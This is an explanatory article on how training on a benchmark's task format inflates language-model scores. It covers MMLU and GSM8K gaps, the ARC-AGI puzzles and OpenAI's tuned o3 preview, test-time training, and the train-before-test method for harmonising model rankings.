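The full version adds a random error for each model. Suppose, for example, that α is 0.10 for every tenfold increase in compute and scores start to rise at 10²² operations. An older model with 10²³ operations should then score 0.25 + 0.10, or 35 percent, on MMLU. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 42.3 percent.

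The newer models' estimated lead, θ, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to 0.5 points and were no longer significant, with the older models slightly ahead on MMLU. Older models gained far more from the training, as expected if newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

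The table also shows results for newer benchmarks, for which the researchers reused the same fine-tuned models.

| Benchmark | Gap before (points) | Gap after the same training (points) | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

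The last two rows show that equal training does not always close the gap. This may be because the practice didn't suit the test. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the lead on these two benchmarks could also be a real improvement.

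Among 36 released chat models, the gap similarly fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

### Two ways of recreating the gap

If training on task data explains why newer models outperform older ones, fine-tuning older models on such data should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a copy of each of the larger older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than those of the newer models, perhaps because some newer models had little training on task data. After further training for both the copies and the originals, the difference between them fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

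The second check changed the format of the questions and left the models unchanged. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both have four possible answers per question. The usual way to test a base model on them, called cloze evaluation, doesn't list the options in the prompt. Instead, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the highest. With this method, newer models had no significant lead over older ones on either benchmark.

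The researchers then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, listing four options for the model to choose from. In this format, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the multiple-choice questions reduced the leads to 1.4 and 0.9 points, neither of them significant. Switching MMLU to cloze evaluation also almost eliminated the newer models' lead on that benchmark.

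This is good evidence that memorised answers are not the main explanation, because a model that had memorised the ARC answers should have had an advantage in both formats. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more science. Someone who read their MMLU scores as a measure of knowledge would have overestimated how much the models had improved.

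### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models score no better than guessing, but scores rise quickly once models pass a certain size. Researchers call this emergence. It matters for forecasting because tests of small models would not show what larger ones could do.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on practice questions lowers the training compute at which MMLU scores begin to rise. They fine-tuned the older models and tested them at intervals during the process. Without fine-tuning, scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B, a research model with 6.9 billion weights. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 23 times less and roughly the compute used to train the 410-million-weight version of Pythia.

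The scores also became easier to predict from compute. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63 percent of the variation between models before the training and 95 percent after it. On GSM8K, the share rose from 52 to 86 percent after the models were trained on 320,000 practice problems.

Other researchers had argued that emergence comes from scoring answers as right or wrong, which hides gradual progress. They suggested measures such as the Brier score, which is based on how much probability a model gives to each answer. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp rise on MMLU with the Brier score. Cloze evaluation made the rise much more gradual, even when answers were scored as right or wrong.

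On MMLU, many of the small models probably knew some of the answers but were bad at the format. This explanation is less certain for GSM8K, because a small model could have learned new mathematics from 600,000 problems with solutions.

### What the causal reading assumes

Outsiders can't see how much practice most of these models had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore treat the amount as a hidden variable and their own fine-tuning as an intervention that sets it to the same level for every model. They compare scores before and after fine-tuning to estimate how much of the newer models' lead came from practice. They attribute 7.1 points of the lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K to practice, and about zero to anything else.

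These estimates assume that fine-tuning a finished model works much like mixing the same material into pretraining. In support of this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell newer models from older, fine-tuned ones by compute and score, and it did little better than chance. The estimates also assume that the practice reaches saturation, the point where extra earlier practice no longer makes a difference. Otherwise, newer models would still have an advantage after the shared training. Finally, the equations assume simple relationships, such as the same average benefit from being newer at every level of compute.

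The estimate of "about zero" is also uncertain. The standard error for the remaining effect on GSM8K is 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real improvement of up to about 6 points. For MMLU, that limit is under 2 points.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) suggests that heavy training doesn't always hide real differences between models. Several models fine-tuned for mathematics led their shared base model by an average of 27 points in published scores, and this lead nearly vanished once every model had the same preparation. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's answers, stayed ahead.

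### What developers disclose

Outsiders mostly have to rely on a model's developer to learn what it was trained on. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) checked the leading models of 30 developers for information on how far their training data included the test data. Only nine developers had published enough information. Four had published the training data itself, and five, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3.1, had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data.

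The standard was low, since a developer passed if it gave meaningful figures and clearly described its method. The researchers did not judge whether the method was good. Their survey covered results published before September 2024, so practices may have changed.

Better disclosure of overlap would help identify contaminated scores, but it would show little about whether a model had trained on the test task. A developer could truthfully report no overlap with GSM8K after training on half a million similar problems. Private or newly written test questions have the same limitation. The organisers of a public leaderboard picked GPQA and MuSR partly because they thought models were unlikely to have seen the questions, yet newer models still led on both until all models had the same training.

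Some training that prepares a model for a benchmark would be hard to disclose, even for a willing developer. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, describes choosing pretraining documents by their similarity to a benchmark's training questions. The researchers compare the questions with a sample of 10 million web documents and use the results to train a small classifier that ranks the rest. They keep only the highest-ranked text, usually the top 10 percent.

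Training on this selection took 35 to 55 percent of the compute that strong existing selection methods needed to reach the same scores on ten common benchmarks. The researchers targeted the benchmarks' training questions when selecting text and kept the test sets out. Targeting the test questions instead made almost no difference (the average scores were 62.4 and 62.3), so the gain didn't come from leaked answers. The selected text is mostly ordinary web pages, and a search for benchmark questions in it might find nothing.

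The paper also points out that developers already do something similar when they try different ways of selecting data and keep those that score best on benchmarks. Under Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' broad definition, this is also training on the test task, and few base models are likely to be free of it.

### The case for preparing models

Many users would object only to the leaked answers. People want models that can do useful tasks, and training on those tasks is the obvious way to get them. A developer who excluded all mathematics problems from training, so that a mathematics test would cover an unfamiliar task, would have a worse product.

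Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept this view, or at least think the practice is impossible to prevent. They compare it to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers similarly propose training every language model for the task before comparing them.

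The comparison with athletics is weaker in one respect, because a runner's goal is to win the race, while a benchmark usually stands in for other work that users care about. Practice that raises the benchmark score may not help with that work. In the Apple study, the models whose training data matched the ten common benchmarks did best on those ten. But on 39 other benchmarks, a 7-billion-weight version scored 44.2, while a model trained on data chosen by a standard method scored 46.3.

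Whether earlier training on a task makes a score misleading therefore depends on what the score is used to claim. The insurance company can ignore the 50,000 letters its model was trained on if it only wants to sort similar complaints. If it plans to use the model on a new kind of document, the score of 80 is poor evidence of how well the model will do, and a test on a task it is unlikely to have been trained on would be more useful.

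## The ARC-AGI puzzles and the two versions of o3

One way to test how a model handles unfamiliar tasks is to write tasks that nobody could have prepared for. The computer scientist François Chollet tried this in 2019 with a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI. He had defined general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and he wanted a test that depended on learning during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better on the puzzles than the company's earlier models, but OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the puzzles.

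### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle starts with a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, a rule changes the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain green outlines, and the second the same outlines filled with yellow. If the new grid has an outline with a gap in it, the solver has to decide from the pairs whether to fill that one too.

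Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. A language model usually receives them as rows of digits. The solver gets two attempts. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Solvers need only basic ideas, such as objects and simple counting, which children usually have by the age of four. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

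Each ARC-AGI puzzle comes with its own worked examples, so every ARC-AGI test is few-shot in one sense. But people use the term whether the model has been trained on hundreds of these puzzles or on none.

According to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Chollet's 1,000 puzzles are divided into four sets: 400 public training, 400 public evaluation, 100 semi-private and 100 private. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set. It has to send that set to the developers' servers, so the puzzles could leak.

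### The preview and the released model

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize and OpenAI reported that a preview version of o3 had scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compares this with 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. A second run, with about 172 times as much compute, scored 87.5 percent.

The second run used more compute because the preview produced 1,024 samples for each puzzle, up from 6 in the first run. It used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. By ARC Prize's revised estimate, the first run cost $26 per puzzle and the second cost $4,560.

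ARC Prize labeled the preview "tuned". It explained that OpenAI had trained the model on 75 percent of the public training set (300 puzzles) and had not shared more details.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium effort. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize kept the high-effort result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier, and said the 82 percent was at best an upper bound.

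OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize listed these differences:

| | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ARC-AGI | 75 percent of the public training set | No direct training, but some indirect exposure is likely |
| Compute during the test | More than the released model offers | Limited to the levels on sale |
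| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Product tuning | None reported | Fine-tuned for chat and products |
| Semi-private score | 75.7 and 87.5 percent | 41 and 53 percent |

### Why the drop doesn't measure the effect of the puzzles

The preview's lower score is about 23 points above the released model's score at medium effort. With 100 puzzles, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large. But training on the puzzles was one of several changes, so the gap doesn't measure how much the 300 puzzles helped.

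Compute could explain a large part of it. The preview gained about 12 points from 172 times the compute. The released model also gained 12 points when moved from low to medium effort, which only about doubled its cost per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, a harder second version of the benchmark. Extra compute seems to have mattered more at the lower end of the range. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, ARC Prize said that every compute tier of the released o3 was smaller than the version it had tested.

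Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that the released model also scored below the 25 percent OpenAI had claimed in December for FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Practice on ARC-AGI's coloured grids is unlikely to explain that gap. Epoch AI, which ran the later FrontierMath test, said OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more compute or a different selection of problems, so this gap also has several possible explanations.

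To isolate the effect of training on the 300 puzzles, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the preview, identical except that only one had the puzzles in its data, and test both on the same 100 hidden puzzles with the same compute. Each score would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the test might not detect a small effect.

ARC Prize wrote in a December 2024 post that it had not yet tested a version of o3 without ARC-AGI training. It updated the post's cost figures in March and December 2025 but left that sentence unchanged, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of o3 with and without the training.

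### Two readings of "tuned"

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the training set is meant for training. Chollet and colleagues say its purpose is to show the format and let test-takers learn the basic ideas that the puzzles rely on. An OpenAI researcher said in 2024 that the preview was a fully general model, that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data, and that the company had done no further fine-tuning for ARC-AGI. Because each hidden puzzle has its own rule, memorising the answers to 300 others would not solve it.

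But a tiny fraction of the data can still make a difference, as Spiesberger and colleagues found when they mixed a small share of reworded test questions into Olmo 3's training data.

Critics think the test is no longer meaningful once a model has practised the format. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argues that the training turned ARC-AGI into another test of memorised rules. For example, practice could teach a model to read rows of digits as a picture, or to check for symmetry and enclosed areas first. Practice helps people with the picture puzzles in IQ tests in a similar way, even when each puzzle is new.

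The essay also suggests that OpenAI would have published the score of a model not trained on the puzzles if it had been just as good. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI may never have made an otherwise identical model without that training. "Cheated" also seems too strong for something the rules allowed.

Whether the preview had an unfair advantage depends on what it is compared with. Teams in ARC Prize's competitions also build their systems for these puzzles, so it had no unfair advantage over them. Comparing it with GPT-4o's 5 percent is less fair if nobody had deliberately prepared GPT-4o for the test. ARC Prize concluded at the time that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. Its results on the hidden puzzles support this for new rules within a familiar kind of puzzle, but they are weaker evidence that it could adapt to new kinds of task.

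By 2026, Chollet and colleagues had become more worried about familiarity with the format. They argue that a reasoning model can overfit even to hidden puzzles if these are similar enough to the public ones, and they believe this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning referred to digits by the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them, such as green for 3, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours.

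This strongly suggests that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether developers included it on purpose or how much it raises scores. So a model without deliberate ARC-AGI training, such as the released o3, may still have seen the puzzles in training.

### Training during the test

Some systems go further and train on each puzzle as they solve it, which is called test-time training. The system updates its weights on the puzzle's example pairs to get better at producing the second grid of each pair from the first. It then applies the updated network to the new grid. Three pairs are very little to train on, so a system can make more by rotating the grids or swapping their colours.

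Test-time training doesn't fully match any of the settings in the GPT-3 paper. The system gets the same solved examples that a language model would get in a few-shot prompt, but it uses them to change its weights, as in fine-tuning. Its score therefore shows how well the network and the training procedure work in combination when given a few examples. The same network might do much worse if it only received the examples in a prompt.

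This approach has done well in ARC Prize's yearly competition, where systems run without internet access and so can't call commercial models. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a team called the ARChitects won in 2024 with 53.5 percent on the first version of the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues give the leading results for 2025, when the competition had moved to ARC-AGI-2:

| Team | Private ARC-AGI-2 score (percent) | Main method |
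|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03 | Test-time training, with large amounts of artificial puzzle data |
| The ARChitects | 16.53 | A model that repeatedly revises its own answer |
| MindsAI | 12.64 | Test-time training, with altered copies of the puzzles |

The best entry, from NVARC, cost about $0.20 per puzzle. The released o3 had scored 2.9 percent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at medium effort, at $2.52 per puzzle. The two scores come from different hidden sets, and NVARC built its system for these puzzles, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is more capable in general.

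NVARC also shows that "few-shot" may describe only the last stage of a system's preparation. NVARC had about three examples of each hidden rule, but it had already trained on a great many artificial puzzles.

CompressARC, another entry from 2025, had no such practice. Its network has just 76,000 weights, which start at random values for each puzzle and are trained only on that puzzle. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle took about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. Its designers knew the format, but the network had learned nothing from other puzzles, so its score is unusually clean evidence of how much a system can learn from a few pairs alone.

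### ARC Prize's rules and scores in 2026

Under ARC Prize's current policy, a commercial model tested on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 receives the puzzle and returns a grid, with no scaffold and, by default, no tools. ARC Prize reports a single run on the semi-private set and spends at most $10,000 on it. The o3 preview's larger run cost an estimated $456,000, far above that limit. Developers must also agree not to keep the puzzles.

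ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and hidden puzzles. When it verifies an outside team's system on ARC-AGI-1, the two scores must be within 10 percentage points of each other. The o3 preview would have met this standard. In its cheaper run, it scored 82.8 percent on the public evaluation puzzles and 75.7 percent on the semi-private ones. But the check mainly catches systems that have learned particular public puzzles. It can miss the effect of practice with the format, which would raise both scores.

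The rules are stricter about scaffolds than about training. In 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, the game-like third version, from 7.8 to 38.3 percent by preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. It later used the same methods with GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings like these if any customer can use them, but not scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The testing policy doesn't similarly ban training on public puzzles, so a developer can put knowledge of the format into a model's weights but not into its scaffold.

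ARC Prize now publishes ARC-AGI-3 scores both with its standard scaffold and with developers' own general settings. The table combines the October and November scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-scaffold scores from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best result | ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 70.3 |
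| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

Small teams have also caught up on ARC-AGI-2. Four passed 85 percent on the private set in the 2026 competition. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the best system scored 91.25 percent using open-source AI without an internet connection. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch a fourth version of ARC-AGI in early 2027.

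Scores on the first two versions are now too high to separate the leading models well, and the question of how much practice helped o3 has come up again for another model on the third. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, which ARC Prize attributed to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public and could have trained it on similar games.

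The article compares this result with one from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. A test like this is less conclusive than comparing two copies of the same model, but outsiders can run it without the developer's help.

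## Giving every model the same training before the test

When models have had different amounts of practice, evaluators can write unfamiliar tasks or give every model the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the second approach to compare older and newer models in *Training on the Test Task*, first published in 2024. Two of them and another researcher later developed it into a general method for ranking models, called train-before-test.

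In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a weaker student who prepared well for an exam and a better student who prepared less. Anyone who wants the better student has to adjust the results for how much each one prepared. That is hard with people after the exam, but a tester who has a model's weights can copy the model and train the copy.

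### How train-before-test works

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each combination of model and benchmark, they took four steps:

1. They split the benchmark into training, validation and test questions. If it had no validation set, they used 20 percent of the training questions. They capped the three sets at 50,000, 1,000 and 10,000 questions.
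2. They fine-tuned the model on the training questions, going through them five times. They repeated this with three learning rates, which control how much each gradient update changes the weights.
3. They compared checkpoints, the copies saved during training, and kept the one that did best on the validation questions.
4. They tested that checkpoint on the test questions, with no examples in the prompt.

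The third step matters because a learning rate that suits one model may be too high or too low for another. Using separate validation questions to pick the best of many candidates also avoids the inflated score that would come from picking it on the test itself.

The experiment produced 1,464 fine-tuned models from at least 4,392 training runs. To limit the computation, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters and used only models with up to 14 billion weights. When training didn't improve a model, they reported its original score. This rarely happened, and mostly with models under 500 million weights.

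Zhang and colleagues say the method measures a model's potential, meaning the performance it can achieve after training for a task. Direct evaluation measures a model's performance as released. The two can rank models differently. Of the insurance company's two models, the one that did worse with only an instruction outperformed the other after training.

The score shows how well a model performs after one standard training recipe. A developer who had more data or updated all the weights might do better, so the score is not the upper limit that "potential" may suggest.

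### Kendall's tau

If unequal practice is distorting rankings, giving every model the same practice should make different benchmarks agree more about which models are best. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six possible pairs of models, four are in the same order in both rankings and two (A and B, C and D) are reversed, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. If the second ranking were B, A, C, D, only one pair would be reversed and τ would be 0.67. τ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for completely reversed ones.

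The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, which is often easier to interpret than τ. A τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76 percent of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means 88 percent.

### More agreement between benchmarks

Those were the average values before and after training. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, and two benchmarks typically disagreed on the order of roughly 440 of them when the researchers tested the models directly and about 220 after training. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

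| Rankings compared | Average τ, direct evaluation | Average τ, after training |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Nine language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open with each of the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| All 24, counting non-significant differences as ties | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Ten benchmarks with over 2,000 test questions | 0.51 | 0.80 |

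Ranking models by testing them directly can be misleading. On NQ-Open, a version of the Natural Questions benchmark, Qwen1.5-14B has 14 billion weights but ranked 50th out of 61 models in the direct test, one place below a version of GPT-2 with 335 million. After every model had the same training, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 14th. A short period of training seems unlikely to have taught it enough facts to explain the jump, so before training it was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

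Small differences between models can reverse from one benchmark to the next by chance, which would lower τ. But counting such differences as ties closed little of the gap between the two methods, and the gap was slightly larger on benchmarks with many test questions (last two rows of the table).

Putting five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised average agreement to 0.61, a little over a third of the gain that training produced. Such examples may be the closest available substitute for training when a tester can't change a model's weights.

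The fine-tuning might have created the agreement, for instance by favoring models that respond well to this particular training method. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the original models predicted ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025, after the models' release.

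For base models, the perplexity ranking before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. This is good evidence that the rankings after fine-tuning reflect differences the models already had. It also means developers can use perplexity to compare base models with little compute. Perplexity is a much weaker guide for instruction-tuned models, where τ was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text.

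### How much of the agreement is about size

The researchers also put all the scores in a grid, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, and applied principal component analysis. The first component gives each model a single number, chosen to account for the most variation in scores. If that number could predict all of a model's scores exactly, the component would explain 100 percent of the variation. It explained 70 percent under direct evaluation and 86 percent after training. For the Qwen models alone, the figure rose from 74 to 93 percent.

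One reading is that models differ mainly in a general ability, and that much of the apparent variety in their strengths comes from what they happened to practise. But the first component also tracks the computing power used in pretraining. The study ranged from models with 70 million weights to models 200 times larger, and almost any sensible test should put the largest above the smallest. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size:

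| Billions of weights | τ, direct evaluation | τ, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

People choosing a model often have a fixed budget, so they compare models of about the same size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, two benchmarks still agreed on which model was better in only 64 percent of pairs after training, compared with 50 percent by chance. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement because models of the same size are closer in ability and harder to rank. Training improved agreement in every group, but the headline figure of 0.76 overstates how much the method helps with the most common kind of choice.

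Two model families support this interpretation. The Pythia models vary widely in size but were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and their agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models were pretrained with similar amounts of compute, and their agreement rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

Agreement also doesn't prove that a ranking is right, since several benchmarks can all miss the same thing. In 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the tester compares the probabilities a model gives to a few possible answers. Only NQ-Open and GSM8K require the model to write its own answer. The researchers dropped seven other written-answer benchmarks because they were expensive to run and too hard for the smallest models. None of the benchmarks includes long tasks that use tools, so the study can't show whether one number would predict how well a model works as a coding agent.

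### Preparing a model without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions. The mathematics competition AIME, for example, has no official training set. Wang and Heckel therefore developed a version of train-before-test that needs only one labelled example, followed by practice on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It has two stages, both using the reinforcement learning method GRPO:

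1. The model repeatedly attempts the labelled example, and the system rewards correct attempts. This teaches it what kind of answer the benchmark expects.
2. The model answers each benchmark question 32 times. The system treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

For instance, if 20 of the 32 attempts at a problem give the answer 12, the system rewards those 20 even if 12 is wrong. This works when a model's most common answer is usually correct, but otherwise it can reinforce mistakes.

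The correlation between the models' results on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after this preparation. The same preparation also nearly closed the 27-point gap in published scores between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its variants fine-tuned for mathematics. Afterwards, the base model outperformed several of the variants.

Some of the original gap may have had other causes, because the published scores came from earlier papers with their own prompts and settings, while Wang and Heckel ran the later tests themselves. In a smaller comparison, based on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the published scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were 0.6 percent for the base model and 50.0 percent for a fine-tuned variant. After preparation, they were 40.5 and 46.3 percent. The gap narrowed mainly because the base model improved, but the variant also lost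 almost 4 points, so either the settings differed or the extra training slightly harmed it.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead, and Wang and Heckel suggest that it had learned better reasoning from its stronger teacher, not just the format. This exception also shows that giving models the same training doesn't make them all look the same.

Training on the test questions, even without the answers, might improve a model's score only on those questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained 11 small models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores were only slightly lower on the unseen half, so the gains mostly carried over to new problems of the same kind.

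### A clinical benchmark

Wang and Heckel also tried the method on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which a model diagnoses patients from their history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. It has no training set, and making one would require doctors to label cases.

Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, scored 21.9 percent when tested directly and 42.3 percent after the training. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4 to 86 percent. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, reached about the same accuracy as doctors in an earlier study.

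These results show that a low direct score on a specialised benchmark can be a poor guide to how well a model would do after a little preparation. They are weaker evidence that the models are as good at diagnosis as doctors. The researchers gave the models all the information at once, while a doctor normally has to decide which tests to order. The benchmark has a version that requires models to make this decision. A model could also score higher by learning which few diagnoses the benchmark contains, which would not help with a patient who had something else.

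The labelled example was essential here. When the researchers skipped the first stage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93 percent of its responses and scored 25 percent, because the majority vote had rewarded it for repeating its most common answer. Majority voting is also unsuitable for writing code, since two correct programs can look completely different.

### Objections to the method

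One objection is that "the same training" can mean many things. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their own method uses a single labelled example, and changing that example moved the score by less than 1 point.

That comparison favours their method somewhat, because replacing one example is a much smaller change than replacing a whole dataset. It also involved only one model, so it doesn't show whether a poor dataset would lower every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. The objection is less serious for Zhang and colleagues' study, which used each benchmark's own training questions. But on benchmarks without such questions, a tester who picks the training data could favour one model, deliberately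 or not.

Equal training also leaves some unfairness in place. A model that memorised leaked test questions still has that advantage after all the models train on different questions. The study's training questions are all public, so some models may have seen them before and would gain less from training on them again.

The method takes longer than direct testing. For a very small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel measured 19 minutes for direct evaluation, about two hours for their method and more than ten hours for fine-tuning on a large set of mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues reply that testers would need fewer benchmarks if each one predicted the others. That argument is reasonable for ranking models of very different sizes, but weaker for models of similar size, which the benchmarks still rank differently.

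A bigger practical problem is that many commercial developers make it hard or impossible for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues blame the developers and argue that the method gives them a reason to make fine-tuning easier. That may be true in the long run, but for now the method can't rank many of the models people most want to compare.

It is also unclear whether the results hold for very large models. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) covers base models with up to a trillion weights, using a method that requires no fine-tuning. It measures how often a base model gives the better of two answers a higher probability, then compares this with the same models' scores after instruction tuning. But those scores reflect the developer's general post-training, so the method can't confirm that equal training for a specific task would make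 rankings of large models agree.

The most widely applicable objection to train-before-test is that most people use models as released. The 2025 version of the paper recommended making the method a default part of benchmarking, while the abstract of the 2026 version calls it a "complementary lens". Both versions say it should not replace direct evaluation.

In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang recommends direct rankings for people who will use a model as is and trained rankings for those who plan to fine-tune it. Developers can also use trained rankings to choose between checkpoints or mixtures of pretraining data, since a half-finished model may do badly on a direct test because of problems that later training will fix.

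A user might still prefer to test models directly on the benchmark closest to their own work. Zhang and colleagues respond that benchmarks for the same skill often disagree, that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that companies often adapt models before using them. The first two points are good reasons to distrust a single public benchmark, but they don't count against testing the released models on a sample of the actual work, as the insurance company did with its 100 letters.

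### Leaderboards and incentives

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper by Zhang and colleagues for an oral presentation in 2026, which put it in the top 1.18 percent. The group has also published a leaderboard of models' results after training. So far, most of those adopting the approach appear to be researchers who work with downloadable models.

Some follow-up work asks how the method would change developers' behaviour. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a leaderboard as a game in which each developer has a model whose quality is hidden and decides how much to spend on preparing it for the benchmark. The paper proves that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever the developers spend, at least one of them could do better by changing only its own spending.

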